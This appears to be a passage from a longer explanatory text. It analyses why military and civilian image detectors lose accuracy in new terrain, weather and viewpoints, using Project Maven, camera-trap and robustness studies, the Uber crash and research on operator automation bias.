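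*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests for image classifiers, including those whose makers inspected every picture by hand. It adds that the images meant to show familiar objects can be contaminated too. A recent relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images found 2,597, about 5 percent, that belong to none of its thousand classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* therefore takes its unknown objects from that validation set, so that the familiar and unknown images come from the same source.

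When a drone flies over a new region, every frame also has different soil, light and vegetation. A rejection method tested on people from the old region and trees from the new one could therefore get an excellent AUROC and still be useless to an analyst. If it mostly responds to the change of region, it will reject people in the new region along with the trees.

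## What changes of terrain, weather and viewpoint do to accuracy

Project Maven's detectors were trained mainly on footage of deserts and other dry terrain. When the Pentagon used them in the Philippines and then in Ukraine, their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. This is rare public evidence of how a new region affects a military detector's accuracy, but the targets and sometimes the sensor changed along with the terrain. Civilian experiments that change one thing at a time can help separate these causes.

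### Maven in the Philippines and Ukraine

According to *The AI that transformed American warfare*, the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in the Philippines was 30 percent or lower, and that both the objects and the background were different, so the green background may explain only part of the drop.

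Conditions changed even more in Ukraine. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to look for Russian equipment, partly in satellite images instead of drone video. Manson said the algorithms could not recognise tanks, or objects in the snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they could not help check whether a strike had worked. Detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. Models trained in the Philippines failed as quickly as the desert ones, so adapting the software to one new place had not prepared it for the next.

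The scores began to recover after retraining, but Manson didn't say by how much, and she told Hendrix that Maven "still wasn't good enough" in Ukraine. According to the review of her book, Maven produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its first use there. At that rate, a strip of front 100 km long and 10 km deep would have 10,000 false positives. If a typical square kilometre held two vehicles and the software found both, its precision would be 17 percent.

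According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. Maven's rate was lower outside deserts, but the summary gives no figure. It is also unclear whether the people and the software worked on the same images, how long the people had, and whether false detections counted against either.

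Maven's early team had no human baseline, so the 84 percent is useful even without these details. It suggests that trained analysts fail on about one object in six. They may do worse over jungle or snow, so Maven's 30 percent in the Philippines should be compared with analysts' accuracy on Philippine footage. Nobody seems to have published that figure. A detector that is worse than a person can still be useful if it makes different mistakes, but if it misses everything the analysts miss, it adds only speed. If the 60 and 84 percent are recall and the misses are independent, both would miss only 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6 percent of objects.

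The software's speed is an advantage, though. In one case from the book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike, and Maven later found him in the same video in less than a second. This is one case that people on the project had reason to remember, and it doesn't show how often the software would have missed a shepherd.

### Why these figures cannot be pooled

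| Place or test | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% | "success rates" |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | "success rates" in the review, "accuracy" in the interview |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% | "detection scores" |
| Ukraine, long after first use | 10 per square kilometre | incorrect detections |
| Tests reported in 2024 | about 60%, against 84% for people | objects successfully identified |

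These figures, like Maven's early accuracy figures, come without a definition or a threshold, so "success rate" could mean precision or recall. "Detection scores" could mean the average confidence score, which can fall while the bounding boxes stay correct.

Mixing two measures could make a detector seem worse at finding people when it isn't. Suppose it finds 70 of 100 people in both countries, but in the Philippines it also draws 163 boxes around palm trees. An official who compared recall in Afghanistan with precision in the Philippines would report a drop from 70 percent to 30 percent, because only 70 of the 233 boxes in the Philippines are correct. The false detections would make the detector much more annoying to use there, but it would still find the same share of people.

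The Afghan and Philippine figures probably share a definition, because they come from the same book, which compares them directly. There is less reason to think that the Ukrainian scores or the 2024 tests used it. The tests may have involved only military equipment, while the jungle example concerns people. All five rows also go back to one reporter, Manson, who wrote the book, gave the interviews and has said she wrote a magazine story on Maven for Bloomberg. The rows are therefore not independent confirmation of one another, although they are consistent.

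### A new location with the same animals

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, isolated the effect of location using camera traps, which are fixed wildlife cameras triggered by heat or movement. They picked 20 camera locations in the American Southwest and trained their models on pictures from ten of them. Then they tested the models on pictures taken at those ten locations on other days, and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region with the same species.

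| Test | Known locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the whole picture, error | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Classifier on the animal cut out of the picture, error | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Faster R-CNN detector on single frames, mAP | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| The same detector, using its most confident frame in each sequence, mAP | 84.8 | 84.1 |

Cropping the images to the animal removes most of the background, and it halved the error at both known and new locations. But the error was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the background alone can't explain the gap. Lighting, camera type, distance and angle also differ between locations, and the classifier may have learned how a coyote looks in images from ten particular cameras. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

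Detectors lost less accuracy than classifiers, and the loss almost disappeared when they could choose among up to five frames taken about a second apart. An animal behind a bush in one frame may be in the open in the next. Drone video offers far more frames, which is encouraging. However, the averages don't show how many false boxes the detector produced. At a threshold low enough to find 95 percent of the animals, precision was about 1 percent, or roughly 9,400 false boxes for every 95 animals found.

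Adding more images from the training locations improved accuracy at new locations only slightly. With a quarter of the images from each training location, the classifier correctly identified the animal in 80.6 percent of cropped images from new locations. This rose to 83.0 percent with half the training images and 83.4 percent with all of them. Increasing the number of training locations from two to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expect that using far more than ten would help.

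They also estimate that a class needs about 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at new locations as it reaches with 500 examples at known ones. This factor of 20 is rough because it comes from straight lines fitted through widely scattered points. On average, the lines explain only about a quarter of the variation between classes.

This experiment is mild compared with what a military detector can face. The researchers mixed training and test days because a split at a single date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and animals. A detector trained over one valley in summer may therefore face different conditions in the same valley in winter. Moving to another region changes much more. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) warns that accuracy in a new region sometimes "falls off catastrophically", because of both new backgrounds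 and species that the model has never seen. Manson described the same two changes in the Philippines.

*WildIng* (2026) proposes a model for handling such geographical shifts and tests it on animals from the African savanna and from the deserts and woodland of the American Southwest. Like Maven's moves, this comparison changes the terrain, the species and probably the cameras all at once, so it is more realistic than the 2018 experiment but makes it harder to tell what caused a change in accuracy.

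### Snow, fog and darkness

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, tested what happens when the image gets worse and its contents stay the same. They applied 15 kinds of damage to standard test pictures, including noise, blur, compression, snow and fog, each at five strengths. They then divided a detector's average precision on the damaged pictures by its average precision on the clean ones:

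share of performance kept = average over all kinds and strengths of damage / performance on clean images

Faster R-CNN kept 60 percent of its performance on Pascal VOC, 50 percent on COCO and 33 percent on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Cityscapes contains many small objects, as drone footage does, which suggests that detectors will also do poorly on drone footage.

Artificially degraded images may not resemble real weather, so the researchers also tested Faster R-CNN on ordinary driving pictures. They trained it on pictures taken in clear weather or by day and tested it on others taken in rain, in snow or at night. For fog, they used street scenes with realistic simulated fog. The table shows mAP, calculated with the COCO method.

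| Change | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather to rain | 27.8 | 27.6 | 99% |
| Clear weather to snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 85% |
| Day to night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 72% |
| Clear air to light simulated fog | 36.4 | 30.2 | 83% |
| Clear air to dense simulated fog | 36.4 | 18.7 | 51% |

The rain figure is too optimistic for heavy rain, since many of the "rainy" pictures show only wet roads. The snow figure may be too optimistic for the same reason. Even so, a loss of 15 percent is much smaller than the collapse that Manson described in Ukraine. Snow on the ground was probably only part of the cause there, and the unfamiliar tanks, the damage to them and the satellite images must have contributed too. A driver's camera also records cars from a few dozen metres away, on roads that traffic has partly cleared, whereas a snow-covered tank seen from above may be white against a white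 field.

Fog affects a distant camera much more than a near one. The share of an object's light that reaches the camera directly is exp(−β × distance), where β measures the fog's density. The densest simulated fog had a β of 0.02 per metre, so about 14 percent of the light from a car 100 m away got through. A drone 5 km from its target looks through 50 times as much air, so a haze one-fiftieth as dense would let through the same share of light if it filled the whole distance.

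An analyst can't reliably judge how badly a detector will do from how an image looks. Michaelis and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how much image damage changed the pixel values and how much performance detectors lost. The correlation was also the opposite of what one would expect, as detectors kept slightly more of their performance under the kinds of damage that changed the pixels most. Fog and brightness changes alter every pixel but leave local patterns intact, whereas scattered wrong pixels ruin those patterns while barely changing the picture as a whole. A standard measure of perceived image quality predicted the performance loss only slightly better.

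### Unfamiliar versions and angles of familiar objects

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 6,782 pictures of COCO's 80 classes, either in rain, snow or fog or as paintings, handmade models, cartoons, tattoos or sketches. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 37.4 on COCO, 25.1 in bad weather, 16.3 on handmade objects and 9.8 on sketches, and it averaged 16.4 over all six groups. Bad weather lowered its score by a third, about twice as much as snow did in the driving pictures. The two results are hard to compare, because COCO-O's pictures come from internet searches for object names plus terms such as "fog", and they differ from COCO's in more than the weather.

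A military detector probably should not do well on all of COCO-O. The benchmark rewards a detector for marking a toy car as a car, but a military detector that marked an inflatable decoy as a tank would be making the mistake the enemy wanted. Of the six groups of pictures, the weather group is the most relevant to Maven, and detectors did best on it.

Changing the viewpoint can reduce accuracy more than any weather in these tests. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background. The classifier Inception-v3 named the objects correctly 83 percent of the time in 36 ordinary views. When the researchers chose the rotation and position at random, it was correct for only 3 percent of poses on the median object.

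These random poses included upside-down buses and objects very near to or far from the camera, so 3 percent accuracy is too pessimistic for a drone, which never sees a tank from below. But in some cases, turning an object about 8 to 10 degrees around one axis was enough to change a correct answer into a wrong one. Changing the brightness of the light made little difference, though accuracy was already at 3 percent and could not fall much further. The classifier was far more accurate across all poses for ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side. This supports viewpoint as the main cause of the errors.

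Of the poses that caused errors in the classifier Inception-v3, 75.5 percent also caused errors in YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO. The Air Force's target-recognition program also did badly when the view changed from oblique to overhead, although its sensor changed too.

A missing turret changes the shape of the tank itself, unlike a change of terrain, weather or viewpoint. To measure its effect on accuracy, a researcher would have to remove one part from a vehicle and keep the view, light and ground the same, which none of these experiments did.

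These detectors are also old, but newer detectors and vision-language models still do worse when the background changes, as Zlotnikov and colleagues showed for YOLO26 and Bersch and colleagues showed for CLIP in 2026. On COCO-O, the best results in 2023 came from very large models pretrained on huge collections of pictures, in some cases with captions. Mao and colleagues caution that those collections may have contained pictures like the test ones. A detector trained on thousands of pictures of snowy streets is useful in snow, but its score doesn't measure how well it would work in conditions missing from its training data.

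### Does a better score at home mean a better score abroad?

An official who can't test ten detectors in the Philippines might test them in Nevada and send the best one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this is often reasonable. Across the many models they compared, accuracy on unfamiliar data rose with accuracy on familiar data in a nearly straight line. This held for satellite images, wildlife pictures and everyday photographs, and across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier benchmark papers had seen the same pattern.

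The pattern is in how the models rank, so it can hold even if every model's accuracy drops sharply. On COCO-O, a line fitted to 11 older detectors has a slope of 0.45, so a detector that scores 10 points higher on COCO would be expected to score only 4.5 points higher on COCO-O. The table compares this line with actual results. NAS-FPN is another way to combine a detector's feature maps, PVTv2-B2 is a newer network for computing the features, and DETR is a detector built on a transformer.

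| Detector | COCO | COCO-O, expected from the line | COCO-O, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| Faster R-CNN with NAS-FPN | 38.0 | 17.1 | 15.1 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 18.9 | 17.1 |
| Faster R-CNN with PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 20.5 | 24.9 |

DETR beat the ordinary Faster R-CNN by 4.6 points on COCO but by only 0.7 on COCO-O. NAS-FPN raised the COCO score slightly and lowered the COCO-O score. The network that computes the features mattered most, as Michaelis and colleagues had also found for damaged images. A team that picked its detector from COCO scores alone would choose fairly well when the scores were far apart but could easily choose wrong when they were close.

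Even if there were a perfect linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar images and their accuracy in a new place, its slope would depend on the place. A team can only find that slope by testing at least a few models on labelled local images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* tries to avoid the need for labels by comparing how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which a team can measure on unlabelled footage.

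Accuracy on familiar data is not always a reliable guide to accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues report weaker correlations for some artificial kinds of image damage and for a collection of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so the models most accurate on familiar data do worst on new data. This can happen when a model memorises mistakes. If labellers have marked some bushes as people, a large network can fit those wrong labels by using accidental details, such as a particular patch of soil. This barely reduces its accuracy on familiar footage, but in a new place the same details appear in other combinations and raise or lower its detection scores whether or not a person is there.

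Maven's early conditions look close to this, with inconsistent labels and footage from a few regions. Nobody has published the scores that would show whether its best desert models were its worst ones elsewhere, but these conditions make desert scores a weaker guide to performance in other regions than the results of Miller and colleagues would suggest. The review of Manson's book reports that the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021 and 2022, but not how it chose them.

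### Retraining for a new place

To adapt a detector, a team collects images from the new place, labels them, retrains the network and tests it again. Maven's use in Ukraine shows how each step can go wrong.

The team first gathered more satellite images. Manson said in her conversation with Bateman that the new training images showed the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. A column like this is convenient because it contains many examples in one place, and everybody knows what they are. But the examples vary little. The tanks are mostly intact and stand in a row on a road, so a network could learn "row of dark shapes on a road" as easily as "tank". A single tank under trees, or one without a turret, would still look unlike the training examples.

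Labelling usually takes the most work. According to the review of the book, a single algorithm can need up to 10,000 accurately labelled images. At a guessed two minutes per image, that would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 42 people. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, and Manson told The Wire China that problems with labels persist.

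Retraining normally starts from the existing weights, because the network's early filters for edges and simple shapes are useful anywhere. Engineers often mix older images with the new ones, since a network retrained only on the new ones may get better in snow but worse in the desert. In Ukraine, the team called on Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers to improve their algorithms overnight.

Finally, the team has to test the new version on images from days and places that it did not use for retraining. In the camera-trap study, a team that tested only at its training locations would have reported an error of 8 percent on images cropped to the animal, while users at a new location would have seen an error of nearly 20 percent.

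The detector was updated overnight, but Manson stressed that its recovery took time. Kraus writes that the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing Maven's findings to the Ukrainians by May, some ten weeks or more after the invasion. By then the snow had melted across most of the country, so some of the improvement may have come from the change of season rather than from retraining. Testing the old and new models on the same winter images would separate the two effects, but no such result is public.

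Beery, Morris and Yang suggest reducing the work for wildlife cameras by pairing a general animal detector, trained on many regions, with a second model that learns to name the local species from a smaller set of labelled local images. A military version could pair a general detector of people and vehicles with a small model that learns to reject local trees and rocks. The local model would only check the boxes that the general detector draws, so it could not recover a person the detector had missed.

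### Cheaper substitutes for local images

A team that can't yet collect images in a new place can try to make its existing ones more varied. Michaelis and colleagues added a repainted copy of every training image, as Geirhos and colleagues had done with ImageNet, and kept the original boxes, so the copies needed no new labels. Mao and colleagues tested this and several other methods on COCO-O. The table compares these methods with using local images.

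| Method | New work for the team | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local images | Collecting and labelling, up to 10,000 images per Maven algorithm | For camera traps, 500 examples per class at known locations did about as well as 10,000 did for new ones |
| Repainted copies | Computing only | Snow 23.6 to 24.2, night 21.5 to 22.5, dense simulated fog 18.7 to 26.2, COCO-O 16.4 to 20.4 |
| Blending pairs of training images (MixUp) | Computing only | COCO-O 17.7 to 19.8 |
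| First training the feature network on a larger ImageNet | Computing only, since the labels exist | COCO-O 16.4 to 18.7 |
| Rendered objects in odd poses | Buying or building 3D models | Little help with other objects of the same class |

Training on repainted copies recovered about two-fifths of the accuracy the detector lost in dense fog, but only a seventh of the loss in snow and about an eighth of the loss at night. The fog was simulated and the snow was real, which may explain part of the difference. Fog also mainly weakens contrast and fine texture, and a network trained on repainted pictures has learned to detect objects without their original texture. Snow can also cover an object and change its outline. Training on the copies lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points on ordinary COCO pictures and by almost nothing on the street scenes.

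Repainting is therefore a sensible precaution when a team doesn't yet know where its detector will be used, but it is a poor substitute for local images once the team knows. One weakness of this comparison is that the factor of 20 comes from wildlife, and the size of Maven's gain from local images has not been published.

Synthetic images could help with rare sights such as turretless tanks, because a computer can render one from every angle and label it automatically, but the evidence so far is mixed. Michaelis and colleagues cite work by Volk and others in which training with artificial rain improved a detector's results in real rain. They also cite a finding that training on one kind of image damage does not protect a network against other kinds, so artificial rain would probably not help in snow. Alcorn and colleagues supplemented a network's ordinary training pictures with renderings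 of their 30 objects in poses that had fooled it, but the network still did poorly on other objects of the same classes. Thousands of objects might work better than 30, but a team that renders only one model of tank should not expect its detector to recognise other models.

The Pentagon has also tried collecting local images before a war starts. In 2023, it began a large effort to gather pictures of Chinese vessels. The Maven team also wanted recordings from the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft for an algorithm to find submarines, but discovered that the crews wiped their hard drives after every mission. The team eventually got such data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, infrared sensors and ships. Officials later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still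 lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data. On a small drone boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking, and a second lens would probably help more with that than another 10,000 pictures of ships.

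## How operators receive and act on false detections

Even a detector that almost never mistakes a tree for a person can show an operator mostly trees. This happens where people are rare. Suppose a drone surveys 100 square kilometres that contain 20 people and 50,000 natural objects of roughly human shape, such as shrubs, stumps and boulders. The detector finds 80 percent of the people and marks only 0.1 percent of the natural objects as people:

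correct detections = 0.80 × 20 = 16

false positives = 0.001 × 50,000 = 50

precision = 16 / (16 + 50) ≈ 24 percent

If a detector searches an area with 20 people and 50,000 natural objects, finds 80 percent of the people, and mistakes one natural object in 1,000 for a person, it draws 16 correct boxes and 50 false ones. About three of every four boxes are wrong. With 2,000 people in the same area, it would draw 1,600 correct boxes and the same 50 false ones, so 97 percent of its boxes would be correct. For at least half its boxes to be correct with 20 people, it could mistake no more than one natural object in 3,125 for a person.

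A detector with 24 percent precision can still be useful, because the analyst has 66 boxes to check instead of 50,020 objects. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Manson told The Wire China that Maven was ideally meant to have algorithms search areas too large for people, and have people verify what the algorithms found.

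Raising the threshold removes false boxes but also makes the detector miss more people. The table extends the example under the assumption that the raw scores of people and natural objects follow two bell curves of equal width. Real scores won't be this regular, but the tradeoff goes in the same direction.

| Natural objects marked as people | False positives | People found, of 20 | People missed | Precision |
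|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 24% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 70% |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 7.4 | 12.6 | 94% |

The best row depends on how the detections will be used. At 20 seconds per box, checking takes almost three hours in the top row, 22 minutes in the second and under 3 minutes in the bottom one. A rescue team might accept three hours of checking if it means missing only one person. A crew checking whether a field is empty before a strike also needs high recall, but it may have only seconds to review the boxes.

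The analysts who check the boxes determine how many errors get through. If an analyst accepts 90 percent of the correct boxes and 10 percent of the false ones, about 14 people and 5 natural objects remain, and precision rises from 24 to 74 percent. If the analyst accepts everything, precision stays at 24 percent. If the analyst has stopped looking at the boxes, the 16 correct detections go unused.

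### Ten false detections per square kilometre

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine. This is the only public figure for Maven's false positives by area. At that rate, the invented area of 100 square kilometres would contain 1,000 false boxes instead of 50.

Maven was looking mostly for military equipment there, and equipment near a front can be much denser than people in an empty valley. If the software correctly found ten vehicles per square kilometre, its precision would be 50 percent, compared with the 17 percent calculated earlier for two per square kilometre. At ten seconds per box, one analyst would still need almost 28 hours to dismiss the 10,000 false positives in 1,000 square kilometres of front.

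Few of these errors can have reached the Ukrainians as targets. Kraus writes that the 18th Airborne Corps shared 70 targets with Maven's help on some days and 267 on its busiest. If large areas typically produced ten errors per square kilometre, nearly all of them were removed before the corps shared its targets. Analysts may have removed them by eye or by checking other intelligence, or the team may have set a higher threshold for the detections analysts saw.

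It is also unclear what counts as incorrect. A truck labelled as a tank may count as an error, although an analyst would still want to know about the truck. The ten may have come from a single image or built up over repeated passes.

### From boxes in single frames to tracks

The flicker in Somalia came from scores that crossed the threshold from frame to frame. If a detector found a man in 80 percent of frames, and each frame were independent of the last, his box would disappear about five times per second in video at 30 frames per second (30 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4.8). Neighbouring frames are very similar, so real flicker is slower, but at 80 percent recall it can still be very unpleasant to watch.

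A tracker reduces flicker by linking detections across frames. It predicts where an object's box should be in the next frame from the object's recent positions, then looks for a new detection that overlaps the prediction. If it finds one, it extends the track. A detection that matches no track starts a provisional one, and a track that goes unmatched for too many frames ends.

The software can show only tracks that have, for example, detections in at least three of the last five frames. If the frames are independent, a man detected in 80 percent of them passes this test 94 percent of the time. A patch of glare that produces a false box in 10 percent of frames passes less than 1 percent of the time, but a tree that the detector mistakes for a man in 90 percent of frames passes 99 percent of the time. The tracker therefore hides most false boxes from glare but gives the tree a steady box, which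 may convince an operator more than a flickering one.

Many trackers also use a lower threshold to continue a track than to start one. With a starting threshold of 0.5 and a continuing threshold of 0.3, the man from the earlier example who scored 0.53, 0.48 and 0.55 keeps his box throughout. A shrub that scores 0.52 once, when the light catches it, and 0.35 afterwards also keeps its box.

Movement can also help distinguish trees from people. The tracker must first subtract the camera's motion, or every tree will appear to move as the drone passes. After that, a "person" who has not moved for an hour is probably a tree. A rule that deletes motionless detections would remove many trees from the screen, but also anyone lying in wait.

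### The pedestrian whose label kept changing

On 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows in unusual detail how a tracker can fail with a real person. It lists how the system classified her after detecting her and where it expected her to go.

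| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
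| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Uber's system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an object classified as "other" as stationary, and expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Her positions over time, even without a label, would have shown her crossing towards the car. Uber later changed the software to use tracking history.

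When Uber's self-driving system recognised an emergency, it suppressed its planned braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

The system did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to stop. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and change its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. With those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The system had detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. It was also designed not to brake hard just to soften a collision it could not avoid.

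The operator was the remaining safeguard. Video from inside the car shows her looking down until about a second before the crash, and phone records show that she was streaming a television show. Besides her inattention, the NTSB faulted Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars, which increased the demands on the one who remained, and for rarely checking whether operators followed its procedures.

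A drone's tracker that links only boxes of the same class has a similar weakness to the car's. If the detector's label for a crouching man switches between "person" and "vehicle" every few frames, each short track may end before it has enough detections to appear on the screen. The car's case does not show how often a drone's tracker will fail, because the car also used lidar and radar, and its error was to misclassify a real person.

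### Operators who stopped using the software

In Somalia, the operators stopped using Maven. Manson told Texas Public Radio that the early errors caused "fury and a lack of take up". Kraus quotes her book's remark that the software "may as well have been in a closet". Manson told Hendrix that the algorithms also integrated poorly with the military's older systems, so it's unclear how many operators would have kept using a version that flickered less but was just as awkward to run.

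Ignoring a detector that often gives false alarms can be sensible, because an analyst who checks every box has less time to watch the rest of the scene. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested a similar trade-off with students who had to keep up a tracking task while an automated aid warned them of faults on another display. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made the students less willing to act on warnings and less willing to trust the aid when it gave none, whereas misses seemed to reduce only the latter.

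In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined results from 20 studies and estimated that people perform worse with an aid than without one when its reliability falls below about 70 percent. Maven's reported percentages can't be compared directly with that threshold, because the studies didn't measure reliability as precision or recall for boxes on drone video. Still, the result is consistent with the operators' reaction to software that was wrong more than half the time.

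Maven's team responded by sending someone who knew the work of a drone analyst. According to Manson's interview with Hendrix, this person effectively provided free labour alongside the analysts and persuaded them to try the algorithms again and help adjust how they used them. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob. A blob could hide something on the person's shoulder, such as a weapon. At the earlier example camera's 9 cm per pixel, a metre-long rifle is about 11 pixels long and one pixel thick, so even a small blob could cover the evidence an analyst most needs.

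A better display can make a detector's errors quicker to handle, though it does not make the detector more accurate. An outline lets the analyst see at once that a box contains a tree. It also helps if the analyst can dismiss the tree once and the software saves its position, so that the analyst doesn't have to reassess it every time the drone circles back.

### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Other users came to trust Maven. Kraus quotes an officer who agreed with the algorithm in a "rapid staccato" of "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) describes what appears to be the same man, an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but grew to trust the software, then clicked "accept" with little information about why it had flagged each target.

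This may be automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without checking it enough, or a reasonable response to a tool that had become good. Neither account gives the number of detections he accepted, how many were wrong, or how long he looked at each. Accepting a detection did not necessarily mean deciding to strike. Manson told Hendrix that the people building Maven Smart System, the project's targeting platform, counted six points in their decision process that involved a human. With the software, computers took over at three and the human became a supervisor at one, while a commander still made the final decision to hit a target.

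Later checks help only if they use different evidence. If an analyst accepts a target because the detector drew a box around it, and a commander approves it on the same basis, the second approval adds little evidence. A second sensor, another viewing angle or a report from the ground could show that the "person" is a tree.

Speed makes such checks harder. According to GZERO Media, the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. With the same number of people checking them, each target would get a fifth as much time.

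Experiments suggest that people will abandon a correct judgment because a machine's advice contradicts it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers identified enemies and civilians from uncertain images in a simulated drone task, then received advice from a robot. When the advice contradicted their choice, they reversed it in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The advice was random, so the reversals can't be explained by the robot usually being right. The volunteers were not trained analysts and no lives were at risk, so officers might resist such advice more.

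Experience with AI seems to change how people use its advice. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little more tended to over-rely on it, and this effect levelled off among those with the most experience. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a brief introduction to a detector could take them from rejecting its output to trusting it too much.

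The artillery targeter's change of mind also suggests a danger when a unit moves to new terrain. Suppose an officer works in a region where 95 percent of boxes are correct, and learns that checking them is mostly a waste of time. With the same habit in the valley with 20 people, the officer would accept all 50 natural objects as people. The confidence scores may not reveal the problem, because scores calibrated on familiar terrain are not necessarily calibrated on new terrain.

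### People whom the analysts had missed

Maven's first success in Somalia came during a live raid, when an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Failing to spot a hidden person could get troops on the ground killed. Manson told Hendrix that even the person sent to promote the software had thought it would never work.

A typical false positive also looks like a box on a bush, so an analyst who had learned to dismiss every "person" in vegetation would have dismissed this one. This detection shows that the detector could find people the analysts missed, but we can't infer from one success how many earlier boxes on bushes contained nobody.

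People miss more things when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images similar to baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Drone analysts who watch empty ground for hours have a similar problem.

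This is a reason to use a detector even if most of its boxes are wrong. In the invented valley, only 0.04 percent of the person-like objects are people, but 24 percent of the boxes contain a person. If Wolfe and colleagues' result carries over, an analyst checking those boxes should miss fewer of the people in them than an analyst searching the whole landscape would. The analyst still has to look outside the boxes for the four people the detector missed.

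In the other well-known success, Maven took less than a second to detect a man whom an analyst took 40 seconds to notice. Manson told Texas Public Radio that he was a farmer whom the US was about to target, while the review *Point, click, destroy* calls him a shepherd who walked into view. In both accounts, people noticed him in time. The review adds that the team ran Maven on the same video as a test, so the software played no part in preventing the strike.

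The 40 seconds and the one second also measure different things. A detector that processes every frame can mark a man almost as soon as he appears, but an operator still has to notice the box, decide that it doesn't mark another tree, and tell the crew. That might take five seconds when the display has no false boxes and much longer when it has 50. A team could measure the benefit by giving some analysts the video with boxes and others the same video without them, then comparing how soon each group calls off the strike. It would also need ordinary footage without a shepherd, to count the interruptions caused by false boxes.

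Manson also said that Maven sometimes found Marines in a battle quickly enough for others to count them, confirm that they were safe and then call in a missile. In this use, a missed detection is more dangerous than a false one. If the software marks nine of ten Marines and nobody knows there should be ten, the tenth Marine's position looks empty on the display. The detections are a useful check when operators know how many Marines there are and have radio contact with each, but they can't establish by themselves that no friendly soldier is near the target.

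A US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul during the 2021 withdrawal. One Maven team member wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Kraus points out that Maven played no part in that strike. The claim could be true, but only if the software had detected the civilians and the crew had believed it. It is weaker evidence than the shepherd case, where the team did run Maven on the video.

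### The school in Minab

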